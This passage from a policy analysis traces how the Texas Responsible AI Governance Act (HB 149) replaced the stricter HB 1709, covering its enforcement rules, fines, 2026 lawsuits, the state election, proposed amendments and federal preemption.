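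The Senate cut the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council from ten members to seven by removing its two legislators and one of the governor's appointees. The bill Capriglione filed already barred the council from issuing binding rules, which addressed the main complaint about the council proposed in HB 1709. The Senate also kept the sandbox but required businesses to get approval from any agency that would normally regulate them.

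These programmes needed money that the bill did not provide. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated the cost to the state at about $24.9 million through August 2027. The final law lets agencies postpone duties that the legislature has not specifically funded.

### How enforcement works

Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149. The attorney general's office must set up an online complaint form by 1 September 2026, eight months after the law takes effect. After receiving a complaint through the form, the attorney general can demand information about the system's purpose, training data, performance, known limitations and safeguards. For several of these items, a "high-level" description is enough.

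The cure period works much as it did in HB 1709 but lasts 60 days. The company must also make any policy changes needed to prevent another violation. The House version also required the company to inform the council and, where technically feasible, the person who complained, but the Senate dropped that requirement.

The fines depend on whether a court considers the violation curable:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for breaking a written assurance to the attorney general
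- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

The lowest range of fines is far below HB 1709's fine for an ordinary violation, while the other ranges stayed the same. State agencies can still impose the licence sanctions and fines proposed in HB 1709, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended them.

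The law also gives companies a defence if they both discover a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Companies that discover a violation through outside feedback, testing or state agency guidelines can use the defence without following a framework.

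The filed bill required a company to discover and cure a violation before it could use this defence, but the final text mentions only discovery. Under a literal reading, a company could find a violation in testing, leave it in place and still escape liability, though a court might well reject that reading. The defence also fits poorly with bans that depend on intent, since a company that deliberately built a discriminatory system would hardly need a test to discover the discrimination. Another leftover from the earlier approach is a presumption that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care.

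### One landlord under three texts

Suppose a landlord with thousands of apartments uses an AI score to screen tenants. The score counts for 40 percent of each decision, income for 35 percent and references for 25 percent. The score leads the landlord to reject applicants from one ethnic group more often than others, though nobody intended this.

The score weighs more than any other factor, so the system is high-risk under the October draft and, assuming the score is likely to alter the outcome, under HB 1709 too. Both texts require the landlord to assess the system regularly and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Under HB 1709, a landlord who learns that the score has caused unlawful discrimination must tell the affected applicants and the state.

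Now suppose the landlord lowers the score's weight to 30 percent and raises the weight of references to 35 percent. As with the loan officer's credit score, the system stays high-risk under the October draft but not under HB 1709, even though the software could still determine the outcome for many borderline applicants.

HB 149 applies in the same way whether the score counts for 40 percent or 30. The landlord does not have to assess the system, tell applicants about it or explain a rejection. The unequal results break the law only if the landlord intended to discriminate, and they cannot prove that intent by themselves. The attorney general could act if the landlord had chosen the score to keep that group out.

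Other civil-rights law still applies to the landlord. The US Supreme Court held in a 2015 Texas case that the federal Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and HB 149 does not affect that right. A rejected applicant could sue over the same score but would have to show that it caused the disparity, and the landlord could argue that the score serves a legitimate business need. HB 1709 might have revealed the disparity earlier, at least at the 40 percent weighting, because it would have required the landlord to look for it.

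### The votes and the governor's signature

The House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April. Capriglione told NY1 (2025) that the bill had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk, while critics argued that it could put American developers at a disadvantage against China. The conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation praised the sandbox and the protection from expensive lawsuits in *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House*, and David Dunmoyer called the bill the work of "hundreds of stakeholders".

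Other groups disagreed about how much of the bill was left. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* described even the filed version as "far-reaching and prescriptive" and recommended that legislators vote against the bill unless they amended it. The Transparency Coalition, which had supported HB 1709, wrote in *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) that the refiled bill's main provisions were largely limited to government AI. That was true of the disclosure duty and the bans on social scoring and biometric identification, but the bans on intentional discrimination, incitement and illegal sexual imagery also applied to private companies.

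The Senate passed its version by 31 votes to 0 on 23 May. A week later the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17, with more votes against than in April.

Governor Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws as part of a federal budget bill. In a message attached to the signed copy, he noted that states that ignored the moratorium could lose substantial federal funds. He wrote that he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say", and instructed state agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect the funding if Congress did prohibit enforcement. He did not discuss HB 149's contents in the message. On 1 July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

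## The law in force and the lessons drawn from it, January to December 2026

HB 149 took effect on 1 January 2026. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, reported on 5 June that the state had sued no one and imposed no penalties under the law. Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), a guide written by the law firm Sidley Austin and last updated on 21 May, also found no enforcement.

### The complaint form, the sandbox and the council

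The timetable for the complaint form may explain part of the delay. HB 149 lets the attorney general demand information from a company after receiving a complaint through the form, which his office had until 1 September to set up. *TRAIGA Enforcement Starts September 1*, advice to Texas businesses from the technology vendor Infonaligy, treated that date as the start of enforcement. This was misleading because, from 1 January, the attorney general could notify a company of a violation and sue if it did not fix the problem within the 60-day cure period. But until the form opened, he apparently could not use HB 149 to make a company hand over evidence first.

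A separate section of state law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026), also requires the attorney general to create a web page for complaints about AI systems. One page could probably serve both purposes.

The sandbox was slow to start as well. According to Chambers, the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, had not publicised a standard way to apply by late May. By early June it had announced no participants. A lack of funding may be one reason, since HB 149 lets agencies postpone duties that the legislature has not specifically funded, though neither Chambers nor Driscoll mentions funding.

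Companies also have less reason to join the sandbox than they would have had under HB 1709. The earlier sandbox would have freed them from impact assessments and similar duties, which HB 149 does not impose on anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that the bans apply even inside the sandbox. A company gets up to 36 months to test a product without a licence or registration that another Texas law would require. In return, it must report quarterly on the system's performance, risks and consumer feedback. The exemption might suit a start-up in medicine or finance, but it offers little to a company whose product needs no licence.

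Driscoll reported that the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council had issued no guidance by June. The council cannot make binding rules, so the lack of guidance did not change what companies had to do.

### Lawsuits under older laws

Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, has pursued AI companies mainly under laws older than HB 149. One is the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's general consumer protection law. In September 2024 he used it to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which had sold generative AI to Texas hospitals and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The company agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to give customers documents on the system's training data, intended use and known limitations. HB 1709 would have required all developers of high-risk systems, except small businesses, to give their customers a similar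 report.

On 23 October 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and had helped mass shooters, according to Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. HB 149 bans building or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Under that ban, even if Paxton proved that ChatGPT had encouraged a suicide, he would still need evidence that OpenAI meant it to do so.

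A consumer protection claim avoids that problem. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the suit as alleging breaches of consumer protection laws, and Klibanoff does not mention HB 149. In a deception case, the state can compare what a company told the public with how its product behaved. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, show that old or obscure statements can count as violations even if no consumer relied on them. When Texas sued the gaming platform Roblox in 2025, it cited a blog post from 2009 and argued that it did not have to allege any injury.

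The remedies Paxton wants from OpenAI also go well beyond HB 149. He has asked the court to order the company to block minors from its product and to get approval from a court-appointed evaluator before releasing new models. HB 1709, which critics compared to European regulation, would not have required approval before a release. These are only requests, and Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*, thinks several of the allegations lack strong evidence or have legal weaknesses. Still, a company that welcomed the end of HB 1709 because it disliked checks before release could face stricter ones through a lawsuit.

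Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026), a law firm's alert from May, called Paxton's approach "regulation through enforcement". The approach works best against companies that advertise. If a vendor promises landlords that its tenant-screening score is free of bias, the attorney general can test that promise. He has much less basis for a case against a landlord who uses a biased score and tells applicants nothing about it. HB 1709's duty to look for discrimination was meant for such cases, and consumer protection law does not replace it.

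### The 2026 election

On 3 November Republicans lost the governorship and every other statewide race (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). Gina Hinojosa will replace Governor Abbott in January. Nathan Johnson, a state senator from Dallas, will replace Paxton, who ran for the US Senate and lost. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* noted that both winners had pledged more industry regulation and consumer protection.

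Johnson's election matters more for HB 149, because only the attorney general can sue under it. He voted for the bill as a senator in May 2025, as did the other 30 members of the Senate.

In August 2026 Johnson promised an "AI audit", a review of Texas laws on consumer protection, competition and employment. He said he would give the legislature a list of recommended changes within 30 days of taking office. He told Axios (*Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan*, 2026) that the state's AI laws fall short and that, for example, employers do not have to disclose that they use AI to decide whom to fire. Johnson may therefore ask for a disclosure duty that even HB 1709, Capriglione's stricter bill, did not clearly contain, since its definition of a consumer excluded people acting in an employment context.

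He will have to work quickly. The deadline for filing new bills in 2025 was 14 March, and a similar one in 2027 would leave legislators only a few weeks to turn his list into bills.

Johnson also accused Paxton of sparing companies connected to Elon Musk, who helped fund Paxton's Senate campaign, and promised not to be selective. An obvious test of that promise is Musk's chatbot Grok, which users have used to make sexual deepfakes, including of children. Klibanoff reported in October that Texas had taken no action against Musk, while California's attorney general had opened an investigation. HB 149 would be a poor basis for a case because its ban covers only systems built with the "sole intent" of producing such images, and a general-purpose chatbot has many other uses. Johnson would probably have to rely on consumer protection law, as Paxton did, or on narrower laws about deepfakes.

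In *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026), a Texas Tribune interview reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror, Johnson listed consumer protection and competition among his most urgent priorities. Paxton's office has dropped almost two dozen contentious cases since the election. None of the examples in the article involves AI, so Johnson will probably inherit the suit against OpenAI and have to decide whether he still wants a court to vet new models.

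Hinojosa's main pledge on AI concerns data centres. Quasim (2026), in *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion*, reported that she wants stricter rules to protect residents. In TechRadar's *'I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas'*, she criticised AI firms but said she did not hate data centres themselves. These promises are not directly connected to HB 149, but as governor she will appoint some of the AI council's members and can sign or veto any bill that changes the law.

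### HB 914 and the 2027 session

Driscoll predicted in June that HB 149 would be the same two years later. That now looks less certain, because at least one bill filed ahead of the 2027 session would expand it. Legislators filed more than 1,200 bills on 9 November, the first day of filing for that session, according to Ardary (2026), *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*.

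Representative Suleman Lalani's HB 914 would extend the duty to disclose AI use from government agencies to businesses. 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI* explains that companies would have to tell consumers, before or at the start of an interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system. The bill would take effect on 1 September 2027.

HB 914 would bring back only part of what Capriglione cut in 2025, although it would cover more systems. HB 1709 would have required notice only for high-risk systems, so it would not have covered an ordinary customer-service chatbot, as HB 914 would. But HB 1709 would also have required the company to explain what decision the system might make and which factors counted, while HB 914 would require it to disclose only that the system is AI. Neither bill would clearly help a tenant whose landlord consults a score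 in private.

The details of the existing duty would matter to businesses if HB 914 simply extends it. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* lets an agency give the notice through a link to a separate web page, but forbids "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. A company could probably comply cheaply by providing a link, which some customers would never open.

HB 914's larger effect would be on enforcement. Most of HB 149's prohibitions on private companies depend on intent, which is much harder to prove than a missing notice. The attorney general can confirm that a notice is missing just by looking at the company's website or calling its helpline. If HB 914 keeps the current enforcement rules, a company would still have 60 days to fix the problem before he could sue.

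### Federal preemption

On 11 December 2025, three weeks before HB 149 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws that deserved a challenge. The order also let federal agencies withhold some grants, including money for rural broadband, from states that enforced those laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the loss of grants would put pressure on Texas. Abbott had already told state agencies to protect federal money when he signed the bill.

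Driscoll thinks HB 149 is fairly safe. He describes the task force's targets as laws that require bias testing or make companies alter truthful outputs, and HB 149 does neither. Chambers is more cautious, because the order's broad wording could reach any state law and the Commerce Department had not published its list by early April. Driscoll's argument would be weaker if HB 914 amended the law, because the order also singled out disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment, and a new duty on businesses could attract attention.

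In June 2026 two members of the US House, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. HB 149 bans both developing and deploying certain systems, so the draft might block its rules on developers but leave those on deployers, depending on how a court read "targeting".

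General consumer protection laws have better prospects. A White House policy framework of 20 March 2026 supported letting states keep their traditional powers to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Paxton's demand that an evaluator approve OpenAI's new models would interfere with the company far more than anything in HB 149, yet it is based on the kind of law that the framework would preserve.

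### The lessons people have drawn

Driscoll mainly concludes that states should ban specific harmful conduct instead of telling companies how to manage their systems. He argues that such a law can survive federal scrutiny, carry serious penalties and still give businesses room to operate. HB 149 has been easier to defend politically than HB 1709. But a law the state has not used is also unlikely to provoke a legal challenge, and five months without a case is little evidence of whether the bans deter anyone.

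Critics reply that the intent test makes the bans too hard to enforce. Driscoll partly agrees. He notes that the Deceptive Trade Practices Act requires less proof, and he attributes the end of HB 1709 to industry opposition as well as the Trump administration. Chambers contrasts HB 149 with New York City's law on AI in hiring, which does not require proof of intent and obliges companies to take steps against discriminatory outcomes. Paxton's choice of older laws fits the critics' account but isn't conclusive, because he was using those laws before HB 149 existed, and they also allow him to sue over privacy and advertising, which HB 149 mostly does not cover.

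Driscoll also expects the first case about biased results to force courts to reconcile two provisions of HB 149. One requires courts to read the law broadly to protect the public, but under the other, disparate impact alone cannot prove intent. The company being sued would probably win on this point, because courts usually apply a specific rule over a general one.

Driscoll also advises companies to follow the risk framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which he says earns them a presumption of reasonable care. He overstates this reward, since the defence also depends on an internal review and is of little use against bans on intentional harm. Other states that rely on his account might therefore be too quick to conclude that a reward for good practice can replace a mandate. His more practical point is that good records help with any investigation, whichever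 law the attorney general uses.

Texas also offers some support for regulating the government's own use of AI first, an approach Chambers describes as a trend across many states. Abbott signed SB 1964 two days before HB 149. It requires an inventory of state agencies' AI systems and a code of ethics, and it creates a "heightened scrutiny" category for systems that autonomously influence consequential decisions. Texas therefore kept the idea of high-risk AI, but only for the state's own use. Officials can learn how such rules work before applying them to companies, though in the meantime the rules do not help rejected tenants or borrowers.

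The same legislature accepted process duties for private companies when the field was narrow enough. Chambers lists several laws from 2025:

- SB 1188 makes health-care providers review medical records created by AI.
- SB 815 forbids insurance agents to let an automated system make an adverse determination, even in part.
- HB 3133 makes social media platforms accept complaints about sexual deepfakes and remove them within 48 hours.

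None of these laws requires proof that a company intended harm. SB 815 is in one respect stricter than HB 1709, which had dropped the requirement for human oversight. The laws suggest that Texas legislators objected less to duties themselves than to one set of duties for thirteen fields at once. A narrow law also has fewer opponents, and it is easier to explain what it prevents.

Consultation may have helped Capriglione find a text that could pass, but there is no evidence in this case that a broad coalition would have saved HB 1709. The Texas Public Policy Foundation credited HB 149 to "hundreds of stakeholders", which could suggest that sponsors should build a coalition before they file. However, Capriglione had consulted more than 300 people before he circulated the October draft, and he still had to abandon most of it. The near-unanimous votes came after he removed the duties that businesses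 disliked.

### Whether other states followed Texas

Tech Policy Press suggested soon after the signing that the law might become a model for other states. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* concluded, more modestly, that the changes since HB 1709 showed how hard it remains for states to regulate AI. Capriglione had presented even his October draft as friendlier to business than Colorado's act, and HB 149 made the difference much larger.

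Events in other states support Davis Polk's reading better. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI on 24 March 2025, arguing that it would burden smaller companies. HB 149 had been filed only ten days earlier and had not passed either chamber, so Virginia cannot have been following Texas. In Connecticut, James Maroney's bill passed the Senate again in 2025, but the House did not vote on it after Governor Lamont renewed his opposition. In August 2025, Colorado's legislators postponed their act from February to 30 June 2026, which gave them time to revise it.

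All three cases show resistance to the approach that Capriglione abandoned, but none shows another state adopting his replacement. A state that rejects impact assessments can pass a narrow law on chatbots or deepfakes, or no law, without copying the Texas intent test. Driscoll, who thought in June that Texas could become the template, wrote that at least a dozen states were considering AI legislation but named none that had adopted the Texas approach.
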